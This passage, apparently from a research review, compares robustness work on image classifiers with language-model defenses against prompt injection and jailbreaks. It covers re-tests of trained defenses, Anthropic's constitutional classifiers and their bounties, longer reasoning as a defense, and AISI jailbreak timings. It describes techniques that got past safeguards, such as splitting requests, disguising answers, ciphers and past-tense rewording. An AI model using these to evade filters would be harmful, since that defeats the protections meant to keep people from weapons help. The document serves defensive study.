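Similarly, in the competition, 11.1% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode succeeded without a defense and 0.4% succeeded against MELON, yet the study counts MELON as broken. With Spotlighting, the share that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. These shares are only rough measures of difficulty, because participants varied in skill and the prizes rewarded short attacks, which gave people a reason to keep submitting after they had succeeded.

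The scores can't be used to rank the defenses either, as the team warns. The attacks differed, and so did the definition of success. A success against StruQ means the model printed a chosen phrase, while a success against Circuit Breakers means it gave a harmful answer.

Unlike R2D2 and embedding-space training, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign did not search for new attacks against the model throughout its training. Data Sentinel used a min-max objective, but only to train its separate detector. The lack of a search in the other three matters most for the team's explanation of its results.

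### Is this single-step training again?

Nasr and colleagues argue that the three trained defenses repeat a lesson from image classifiers. They wrote that training on fixed or weak attacks doesn't protect against stronger ones, and that only training that optimizes the attack inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it used. They cite the work on single-step training, among other work.

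StruQ and Meta-SecAlign both trained models on injections from a fixed recipe. The models resisted similar injections almost perfectly but failed against attacks found by search. The last-instruction shortcut shows how easily a model learns the recipe instead of the rule behind it.

The comparison with single-step training is looser. That method searched for a new change each time, and it failed because the network learned to give misleading gradients. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign used no search in training, and the attackers who beat them did not use gradients, so misleading gradients can't explain their failure. A closer parallel is the network that Tramèr and Boneh trained against small changes to every pixel and then attacked with large changes to a few pixels.

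Circuit Breakers doesn't fit the explanation. Nasr and colleagues wrote that all three defenses generate adversarial examples for training, but Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers and said the method's main advantage was that it didn't need training against specific attacks. Circuit Breakers more closely resembles the image defenses that changed how a network computes and looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them.

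Even for the two defenses that fit, the study shows that models trained without a search can fail, but not that a search would have prevented the failure. Testing that would require developers to add the search to training and then run the same attack.

### Replies and re-tests in 2026

*SecAlign* (2024), the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign, had already suggested adding a search that optimizes the injections against the model at every fine-tuning step. In a later revision of the Meta-SecAlign paper, Chen and colleagues cited the re-test, accepted that their model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks" and wrote that prompt injection is not solved.

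Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, independently reached the same conclusion. They trained a small attacker model, with four billion weights, on 100 examples from one dataset, let it see only the target's outputs, and tested it on eight defenses and 13 datasets. None of the defenses both resisted the attacker and stayed useful on harmless tasks. Standard reinforcement learning had almost no success against the small version of Meta-SecAlign, because nearly every early attempt failed and the attacker stopped exploring. The attack worked only after the team changed the training to keep the attacker exploring, so a test using only the standard method could have made the defense look robust.

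In October 2026 Sizhe Chen, the lead author on StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, and a partly new team ran the missing experiment. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, attacked the model during training with PAIR, keeping the best of 240 attempts, and taught it to ignore the resulting injections. They also replaced the loss. Write x for an input with an injection and x₀ for the same input without it:

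> loss = −log σ( β log [P(wanted | x) / P(unwanted | x)] − β log [P₀(wanted | z) / P₀(unwanted | z)] )

P is the model in training, P₀ is the original model, β is a setting, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Meta-SecAlign sets z to x and so measures progress from the original model's behavior under attack, while SecPO sets z to x₀ and measures progress from that model's behavior without an attack.

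Suppose the original model favors the attacker's answer by 100 to 1 on x and the wanted answer by 1,000 to 1 on x₀, and training has brought the new model to 10 to 1 in favor of the wanted answer on x. Meta-SecAlign compares the new model's ratio with the original model's ratio on x, which is a thousandfold improvement, and with β = 0.1 the loss is 0.41. SecPO compares it with the original model's ratio on x₀, so the new model is still a hundredfold short, the loss is 0.95, and the gradient on this example is about 1.8 times as large.

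The team tested both methods on Qwen3.6 27B, using the search attack from the twelve-defense study with 800 attempts per task. The attack succeeded 8.8% of the time against SecPO and 78.8% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. The highest success rate among three adaptive attacks was 13.3% against SecPO and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. Scores on nine tests of harmless tasks were about the same as the undefended model's.

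This is the best evidence so far for Nasr and colleagues' explanation, but it also complicates it. Searching for attacks during training cut success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the attack, and the new loss cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. Part of Meta-SecAlign's weakness therefore came from its loss, not from weak training attacks. The team also released the attacks its search had found, and training on this fixed collection without further search still lowered success rates by a factor of 2.5 to 22.5. Stored adversarial images lose their value as the weights change, but for prompt injection, the strength of the stored attacks may matter more than whether the search continues.

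There are two reasons for caution. PAIR and the search attack both use a language model to revise readable text, so the test resembled the training. The developers also tested their own defense, which is how most of the twelve defenses got their original scores.

Companies have begun to train this way too. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained through self-play and then used to harden GPT-5.6. By OpenAI's own assessment, GPT-5.6 is "highly robust to prompt injections and other types of attacks". The paper also reports that the attacker has had less training on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content.

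Prompt injection may be easier to defend against with this kind of training. A developer can remove the injected instruction and use the model's answer to the original request as the correct response, much as an altered picture keeps its original label. A harmful request that a user types directly has no harmless original to supply that answer.

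## Layered filters and longer reasoning as defenses

To handle harmful requests that users type directly, developers can also use separate classifiers to block harmful prompts and answers, or give the model more time to reason before it answers. Neither method involves training the chat model on attacks, and the two are the strongest candidates so far for doing better than the image defenses did.

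### Training a filter from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a filter that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built to guard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It uses two language models fine-tuned as classifiers, one to read the user's prompt and the other to read the answer.

The developers begin with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that sorts content into allowed and forbidden categories. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden. They turn the rules into training data as follows:

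1. A model without refusal training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Language models and other programs vary these texts by translating them, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model that has been given descriptions of known jailbreak techniques writes new attacks.
4. The developers add a large set of harmless requests and fine-tune the classifiers on the mixture.

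When a new threat appears, the developers can edit the rules and generate the data again.

Chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it, so the output classifier has to judge unfinished answers. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold.

On a sample of prompts from people trying to break the system, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude with its ordinary refusal training. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

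### The first 4,700 hours

Those people were red-teamers, who attack a system to help its developers find weaknesses. Anthropic invited 405 of them to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part over two months. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a subject. The red-teamers tried to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

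Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but none answered more than five when the team required full detail. One report initially seemed to succeed, but it relied on a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

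This test was far longer than most image defenses ever got from their own developers, but it has two weaknesses. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable. Also, finding no universal jailbreaks only puts an upper limit on how often red-teamers could find them. If they find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−rT), which is 5% when rT is 3. With T = 4,720, the result is still compatible with about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours.

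Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, objected to the goal, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also show a worrying gap. Anthropic chose the goal because it believed a novice building a weapon would need reliable help with many steps. The most successful red-teamer got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so Sharma and colleagues assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at ten steps in a row is then 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't get the missing ones elsewhere, so Willison's objection still has some force.

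### A cheaper version and the public challenge

Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers on a larger list of allowed content, for chemical weapons only. On 10,000 computer-generated attack prompts, the success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. The increase in refusals was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and it was not statistically significant.

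In the attack test, 5,681 attempts used kinds of rewriting absent from training, which makes it closer to a test on held-out attacks than most evaluations of language-model defenses. But the attacks did not adapt to the classifiers, and the team apparently chose the classifiers' thresholds using the same collection of jailbreaks. A determined attacker would therefore probably succeed more than 4.4% of the time.

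Anthropic tested this in February 2025 by giving the public a week to try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web page for the challenge, reports that about 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and that another came close. The successful methods were of known types, including ciphers, role-play and replacing harmful words with innocent ones.

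Finding one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is consistent with finding none in 4,720. The public attackers also had help from an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated people who kept triggering them.

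### The second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that got past separate input and output classifiers. One splits a harmful request into pieces that look harmless on their own. The other gets the model to disguise its answer so that it makes sense only alongside the prompt, which the output classifier did not see.

The team's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It used 50% more compute than the old pair, so they put a lighter classifier in front of it that reads everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. If the lighter classifier uses a third as much compute as the exchange classifier and passes on 10% of traffic, the total is 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the compute needed to run the exchange classifier on everything. The first stage can be allowed to raise many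 false alarms, because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

In the final version the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the guarded model's own internal activations. The model has already computed those, so the probe costs almost nothing. Training it raises a problem that any running check on an answer has. The label "harmful" applies to the whole exchange, but its opening may be innocent, and ordinary training would punish the probe for saying so. Cunningham and colleagues weighted the loss at each token by the probe's own score:

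> loss = sum over t of wₜ · Lₜ, where wₜ = exp(zₜ) / (sum over s of exp(zₛ))

Here zₜ is the probe's score at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and Lₜ is the usual classification loss there. Suppose a harmful exchange has scores of −4, −4 and +3 at three points, so the probe detects harm only at the end. The plain average of the losses is 2.7, almost all of it from the first two points, while the weighted loss is 0.06. If the exchange is actually harmless, the single high score is a serious mistake, and the weighted loss is 3.0, compared with a plain average of 1.0. The weighted loss therefore suits a filter that stops the answer at the first alarm.

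The table compares four versions. A jailbreak is high-risk if it answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Version | Red-team attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per thousand attempts | Cost relative to the first row | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
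| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and well supported. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and prizes changed. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the new design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but in their own comparison the old design's rate was only 0.073%, so most of that drop did not come from the new design.

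Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and none found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half detail. None found one for the previous version either. But according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for that earlier version, with substantial effort and automated tools, so a bounty program can miss universal jailbreaks.

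### Why a filter may do better on text than on images

An attacker needs only one wrong label from an image classifier, but someone seeking a language model's help to build a weapon needs a long, correct and detailed answer, which a filter can check at every token. Disguising the answer also makes the model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two evasive attacks to Claude Opus 4 as it answered hard science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other.

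Anthropic's filter also has a clearer target, a subject that its developers specified in advance and that few ordinary users ask about. Image detectors tried to recognize pictures that somebody had altered. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten of these detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and concluded that the properties supposed to distinguish altered pictures were not intrinsic to them. The prompt-injection detectors evaded in 2025 by attacks tailored to them had a similar task, since a planted instruction can look like any other sentence.

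Finally, the attacker has to send every attempt to the provider, which can record it, fix the weakness it reveals or ban the account. Researchers who broke image defenses usually had the whole network on their own computers and could try as often as they liked.

The filter is still a classifier, so it has adversarial examples too. An external classifier is usually smaller than the model it protects, so an attacker can look for an encoding that the large model can write in but the classifier can't decode. This may be part of why the probe helps, since it uses the large model's own activations. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's mistakes overlapped less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' mistakes did with each other.

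### Tramèr's proof about detectors

A result from image research seems to count against all filters. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a good detector can build a good classifier from it. Suppose a detector handles every change of up to 8/255, so that it either rejects the altered picture or labels it correctly, and it never rejects the original. The following procedure then classifies pictures correctly after any change of up to 4/255:

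1. Run the detector on the altered picture. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search all pictures within 4/255 of it for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that one.

The search always succeeds, because the original image lies within 4/255 of the input and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original, and within that distance the detector never gives a wrong label. The search may take far too long, but it needs no extra training data, and the evidence from adversarial training suggested that robust classifiers were limited more by data than by computation.

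Tramèr used the proof to check published claims. One CIFAR-10 detector claimed 75% accuracy against changes of Euclidean length 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that length, 1.45. The best known classifier had 30% at that length. Of 14 detectors, 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Either the detectors were an unrecognized breakthrough or they didn't work, and researchers had already broken several of them. Among defenses with mathematically guaranteed accuracy, detectors performed about as well as classifiers did at half the distance. The best classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255.

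The proof doesn't carry over to a harmful-content filter. It needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so that the two steps of 4/255 add up to at most 8/255. Tramèr points out that the proof doesn't cover even a sticker placed on a picture, because the size of a sticker is not such a distance. Text does have suitable distances, such as the number of edited tokens, but the proof also requires everything near the original to have the same correct label, which isn't true of prompts.

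The two tasks also differ in what a rejection achieves. An image detector that rejects an altered picture of a cat avoids deciding what the picture shows, and the theorem shows that avoiding this decision hardly helps. A harmful-content filter that blocks a harmful answer has already given the correct response. So the theorem gives no reason to expect such filters either to fail or to succeed. Tramèr's way of checking claims is still useful. A filter that caught every disguised answer would have to understand any code the guarded model can write in, and nobody has claimed to have built such a filter.

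### Letting the model reason for longer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning helps OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks. They did not adversarially train the models on the tasks tested or tell them about the attacks.

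In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic or mathematics problem and ignore a marked section that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the right answer, or multiply the right answer by 7. The table summarizes these and the other tests.

| Task | Effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic and mathematics with text to ignore | Attack success fell toward zero |
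| Following clear-cut rules | Attack success fell |
| Answering from a web page with planted instructions | Attack success fell to zero in most settings |
| 60 forbidden requests, each combined with 35 known jailbreaks | Worst answers became steadily less harmful |
| Labeling altered pictures | Accuracy rose |
| Forbidden requests that a second model could reword freely | No clear improvement |
| Forbidden requests in the past tense, after many examples of compliance | No clear improvement |

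Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 15.6 to 16.8 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. When the team reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning required no list of attacks, and it makes the model better at ordinary tasks instead of worse.

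### Where more reasoning didn't help

The two failures in the table both involve requests with no clear right answer. Once the second model had removed the malicious purpose from a request, an informative reply often no longer violated OpenAI's policy, but the automatic grader still scored it as harmful. Zaremba and colleagues therefore attributed much of the failure to the grading. They compared the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but can't fix a vague one. They also attributed the past-tense result to ambiguity. Attack success in that test was at most 25%, and one answer that the grader had marked as help with illicit behavior contained, on closer reading, nothing illegal.

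Their attacks were also fairly weak. The model that wrote them had at most 25 tries per problem. The much longer search in the 2025 re-test succeeded in most prompt-injection cases against GPT-5 Mini, a newer reasoning model with no added defense. In Zaremba's tests, an attacker who could insert several token vectors of any size succeeded nearly every time. Longer reasoning helped when the team limited the vectors to a normal size, but attacks with more vectors still worked quite well.

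Longer reasoning also brings new weaknesses. One kind of attack persuades the model to reason less, and it worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Providers can watch for unusually short reasoning, but unusually long reasoning can also be a problem. In the 5% of cases where a model reasoned longest for a given setting, attacks succeeded more often than in typical cases, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. More reasoning helps on average, but an attacker can still succeed by finding the cases where it fails.

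Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 also become more robust with longer reasoning, but only while the reasoning stays hidden. When attackers could see the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This could happen simply because each step is another chance to reveal something harmful. If each step independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one step would is about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100.

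Longer reasoning also seems to work best in models that are already robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation added more robustness when the base model was more robust, and that model size didn't explain the pattern. It suggests light fine-tuning on attacked data to increase the benefit of the extra reasoning. On this evidence, longer reasoning supplements adversarial training rather than replacing it.

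### Hours to a jailbreak

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of commercial models before and after release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 states that AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, and that the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Xander Davies (2025) said this time rose from about 10 minutes to 7 hours.

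Safeguards improved a great deal, but all of them were still broken. Making a jailbreak take an expert seven hours to find will deter many people who would have spent ten minutes, though not a determined group. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, others can use it without any extra work until the provider notices and fixes it. The benefit of those seven hours therefore depends on how quickly the provider reacts.

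The figures also depend on who does the testing. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI access to unreleased prototypes, model versions that lacked some guardrails, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. An outsider without these would probably need longer.

The improvement was uneven across subjects. According to Davies, jailbreaks took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He credited the gains to engineering effort rather than more capable models. Scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, which gives little support to the idea that smarter models will become safe on their own.

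Results from 2026 on hacking requests are worse for the defenders. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document published with the model, records universal jailbreaks in every round of AISI's testing before launch, some developed within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

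According to Penligent's summary, these jailbreaks also seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact. If so, defenders can't rely on the loss of ability that Cunningham and colleagues measured, at least outside weapons science. Hacking is also harder to filter, because security professionals need much of the same help every day and a written rule can't easily separate them from attackers.

Automation may again shorten the time it takes to break these defenses. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Red-teaming hours measure how long people take to find a jailbreak, so they can overstate the protection against a program that runs continuously.

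OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, describes the model as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not claim it is immune. The comparison is based on the company's own tests and on internal and external red-teaming. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more readily when the system has flagged a user as potentially high-risk. An image classifier could not do this because it had no information about who sent the picture. Some of the tests check whether jailbreaks from earlier rounds still work, which is worth doing but covers only attacks that have already been found.

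## Which parts of the comparison hold when attacks have no bound

Researchers have broken most published defenses for image classifiers, and most of the language-model defenses they have re-tested, by designing an attack for each one. But the two fields differed in the rules attackers worked under and in what counted as a failure. The table compares them on six points.

| Point of comparison | Image classifiers | Language models |
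|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may submit | Pictures within a norm ball, such as 8/255 per value | Any text |
| What the defense protects | The correct label of each picture | The rule that no prompt gets a harmful answer |
| How good the search is | PGD finds failures reliably, and AutoAttack gives a standard minimum test | Gradient search is unreliable, and search by a second language model works better but can miss failures |
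| How researchers measure success | Accuracy, which a program can compute | Attack success rate, which depends on the judge, the requests and the number of tries |
| Cost to ordinary use | Lower accuracy on unaltered pictures (93.6% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model, 99.5% for the best ordinary one) | Over-refusal, which researchers can only sample (Llama 3 8B answered 66.0% of a set of harmless prompts before DAT and 46.4% after) |
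| Who finds the best attacks | Programs | Often people (in the 2025 competition, the crowd broke all 29 shared cases and the automated search broke 69%) |

Image researchers' advice to test each defense with an attack designed for it doesn't depend on any of these differences. Tramèr's team worked out what each image defense relied on and built an attack around that, and Nasr's team did the same for text. This method doesn't need a norm ball or a correct label. A model trained on a fixed set of attacks is also likely to fail against others, as StruQ and Meta-SecAlign did. PGD training is harder to carry over because it needs a defined set of inputs and a reliable way to search it.

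### Why pictures need a limit and prompts don't have one

Let f be the model. For an image classifier, developers want the following to hold for each picture x with correct label y:

> f(x′) = y for every x′ in the norm ball around x

For a language model, let H be the set of harmful answers. Developers want:

> f(x) is not in H, for every prompt x

Rando and colleagues describe the move from image classifiers to language models as a shift from a property that depends on the input to one that doesn't. Gilmer and colleagues had good reason to complain that the norm ball had little to do with real attackers, but the image goal needs some limit on how far x′ may move from x. Without one, a classifier that correctly labels a single picture a cat would have to label every picture a cat. The language goal doesn't refer to an original prompt, so a limit would only exclude some of the prompts the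 model has to handle.

This difference also explains why over-refusal is a persistent problem. The norm ball around x includes x itself, so the image goal already requires the right label on the unaltered picture, and a classifier that gives every image the same label fails to meet it. A language model that refuses everything meets the language goal perfectly, so developers have to add a separate requirement to help with harmless prompts.

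Testers also lose a useful check. An attack on images with no limit has to succeed, so if it fails, the test is faulty. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that this check can't be applied directly to chat models. Attacks on text already have no limit, yet they often fail unless a person puts in considerable effort.

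The distinction isn't exact, because the harm in an answer sometimes depends on the prompt, as when a user asks for a copy of a harmful text they supplied. The set H also differs between developers. Schwinn and colleagues note that some tests count copying protected text as a failure, although some models were never meant to refuse it. Averaging results over all kinds of request therefore mixes a model's resistance to attack with its developer's choices about what it should refuse.

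### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues (2025) argue that research on attacks has moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress. They published a revised version of the paper at a major machine-learning conference in 2026.

The problems are harder to define partly because attackers can now do more than choose the input. Someone who has a language model's weights can also fine-tune the model or remove parts of it. This is a real threat because the attacker only wants the harmful information and doesn't mind if the model gets worse at everything else. Allowing the same changes to an image classifier would be pointless as a test, since the attacker could train it to be wrong.

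Jailbreaks are harder to defend against than image attacks because developers have no formula for harm. Without one, they can't search for the worst prompt the way projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the worst picture. They also can't prove a guarantee like the one from randomized smoothing, which needs a distance and a fixed label.

A test can also overstate how well a defense works if the defense includes an output filter that works much like the judge that scores the test. The filter blocks nearly everything the judge would have counted as harmful, so the defense gets a nearly perfect score even if both miss the same harmful answers. Companies update their models without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat a test a few months later.

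Schwinn and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis independently and gave more attention to remedies. They don't want every project to tackle the whole problem of harmful output. Some should use narrow tasks with an exact measure of success:

- Test whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general.
- Train a model to keep a key secret unless it receives a particular hidden input, then test whether an attack can get the key.
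- Run attacks and defenses on open models with fixed versions, and compare them on public leaderboards, as RobustBench does for images.

The hidden key addresses the weakest point of text research, the quality of the search. The developer knows that a working input exists, so any failure to find one is certainly due to the attack. Carlini's team had used the same idea to test ARCA. But the task needs careful design, because if the model reacts identically to every wrong input, the search gets no feedback and can only guess. Failure would then be weak evidence of how well the same search works on real refusals.

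Schwinn and colleagues also list objections to their own proposal. The strongest is that people found some of the most important weaknesses by working on real models. One example is past-tense questions, which the automatic attacks of the time had missed and a narrow task might have missed too.

Schwinn and colleagues also predicted that outsiders would rarely re-test language-model defenses, because the models need so much computation. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defenses, but several of these researchers worked at large AI companies, so the prediction may still hold for groups with fewer resources.

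### A ban on one word

Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images. A classifier has to label pictures of guacamole "guacamole" and never give that label to pictures of cats, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain answers in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can be expressed in many forms.

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tested a very simple ban, under which an answer was unsafe only if it contained the word "purple". They wrote 3,552 questions likely to draw out the word and trained three models, each with seven billion weights, to avoid it.

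On ordinary questions, the best version of each trained model avoided the word every time. When Kim and colleagues added strings found with GCG, the trained models avoided it at most 3.5% of the time. They then trained the models further with ten of these strings mixed in. The retrained models avoided the word every time when tested on ten new strings that GCG had made for the earlier versions. When GCG ran again on the retrained models, they avoided it between 0% and 8.7% of the time.

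Three defenses that work on the prompt (paraphrasing it, showing the model examples of refusals, and filtering by perplexity) did little better, scoring between 0% and 37.5% once the attack took the defense into account. By contrast, a program that searches the finished answer for "purple" can't fail, whatever the prompt.

An exact definition didn't make the models themselves robust. The evidence is limited because the models date from 2023 and the extra training used ten stored strings instead of a continuing search. The training did make the attack harder. Against one model, GCG needed 20 tokens and 100 steps before training, at least 100 tokens and 500 steps after the first round, and 300 tokens and 2,300 steps after the second.

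A fixed ban is easier to check than an image label because a violation is visible in the output itself. If "purple" is banned, a separate program can catch any answer containing the word without understanding the prompt, whereas checking a classifier's label requires knowing what is in the picture. Anthropic's output classifiers use the same advantage.

The advantage shrinks when the banned content is hard to recognize. When Kim and colleagues used the judge from HarmBench as a filter on an ordinary reading-comprehension test, it rejected 64.3% of Llama 2 Chat's answers as harmful. A filter can also miss harmful answers, and some disguised ones got past Anthropic's first classifiers. A model that wrote "purple" in code would pass Kim and colleagues' test for that word, because their definition covers only the word itself, but instructions for a weapon are still harmful in code.

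### Fewer dimensions, and a limit made for text

After Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini agreed that it might. He compared an image classifier with about a million continuous input dimensions to a text model that reads perhaps a thousand words, each chosen from about 100,000 possible tokens.

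The advantage depends on the length of the prompt. There are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of a thousand tokens. The 8/255 ball around a small CIFAR-10 picture holds about 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures, and the same ball around a standard-size ImageNet picture holds about 10¹⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰. There are more possible texts of 40,000 tokens than pictures in either ball. Limiting prompt length gives the attacker fewer options, but reading long documents is among the things people most want language models to do.

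Carlini worried most about checking whether defenses work. He said in the talk that he could do this within two days for an image defense, but that he didn't think anyone in the world could do it for a language-model defense. The 2025 re-test doesn't contradict him, because it only needed one working kind of attack for each defense. Even if text turned out to be the easier problem, nobody could yet confirm a solution, because that would take a search they could trust to find any failure.

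A limit on attacks designed for text would help with checking. Rando and colleagues suggest a prefix of fixed length or a bounded number of changes to a sentence, though they note that most researchers have preferred to study attackers without limits. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) instead limit attackers to prompts that resemble ordinary text.

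They counted pairs of neighboring tokens in a collection of about a trillion tokens. The probability of a token given the one before it is the number of times the pair occurs divided by the number of times the earlier token occurs. For every stretch of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, they computed:

> perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

A prompt is allowed only if every stretch has a perplexity below 38,276, a threshold that accepts 99.9% of ordinary text. If five of the seven pairs in a stretch each have a probability of 1 in 100 and the other two each have a probability of 1 in 10 billion, the perplexity is about 19,000 and the stretch passes. With three such rare pairs, it is about 270,000 and the stretch fails. The limit allows a few very odd combinations but not a long run of them. Because it uses a table of counts instead of a neural network, it has no adversarial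 examples of its own, and anyone can see which pair caused a rejection.

Boreiko and colleagues adapted five attacks to the limit and tested them on ten open models. The strongest attack combines a fixed template with a string found by random search. Its average success rate fell from 89% without the limit to 82% within it. GCG's rate fell from 28% to 24%, and PAIR, which writes readable prompts anyway, stayed at 13%. The low success rates that Jain and colleagues measured against their perplexity filter therefore probably came from a weak attack.

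On small open models, random search did much better than PAIR, which uses a language model to rewrite requests, although the search started from a template that people had written. In the 2025 re-test, however, the strongest automated attacks were mostly language models that revised readable prompts, and they had far more tries than PAIR had on the small models.

Like the norm ball, the perplexity limit lets every team test against the same attacker. But the norm ball also keeps the correct label roughly fixed, while the perplexity limit doesn't constrain what a prompt means. A harmful question rephrased in the past tense passes it easily. A model that resisted every allowed gibberish string could still answer a harmful question written in ordinary language, just as a network trained for the 8/255 ball could still fail on a rotated picture. However, a failure within the text limit is a more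 serious finding than one within the image ball, because any user can type the prompt.

### Go programs, where the goal is exact and the attacker is free

Defenders of language models face both a vague definition of failure and an attacker without limits. The board game Go lets researchers study the second difficulty without the first, because its rules decide exactly who has won. An attacker may play any legal move, even if the resulting position is unlike any from the program's training.

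The best Go programs play far better than any person, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that a specially trained opponent could beat KataGo, the strongest open program. The opponent loses to human amateurs. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures the ring. It won 97% of its games against KataGo, and one of the researchers learned to win the same way without a computer.

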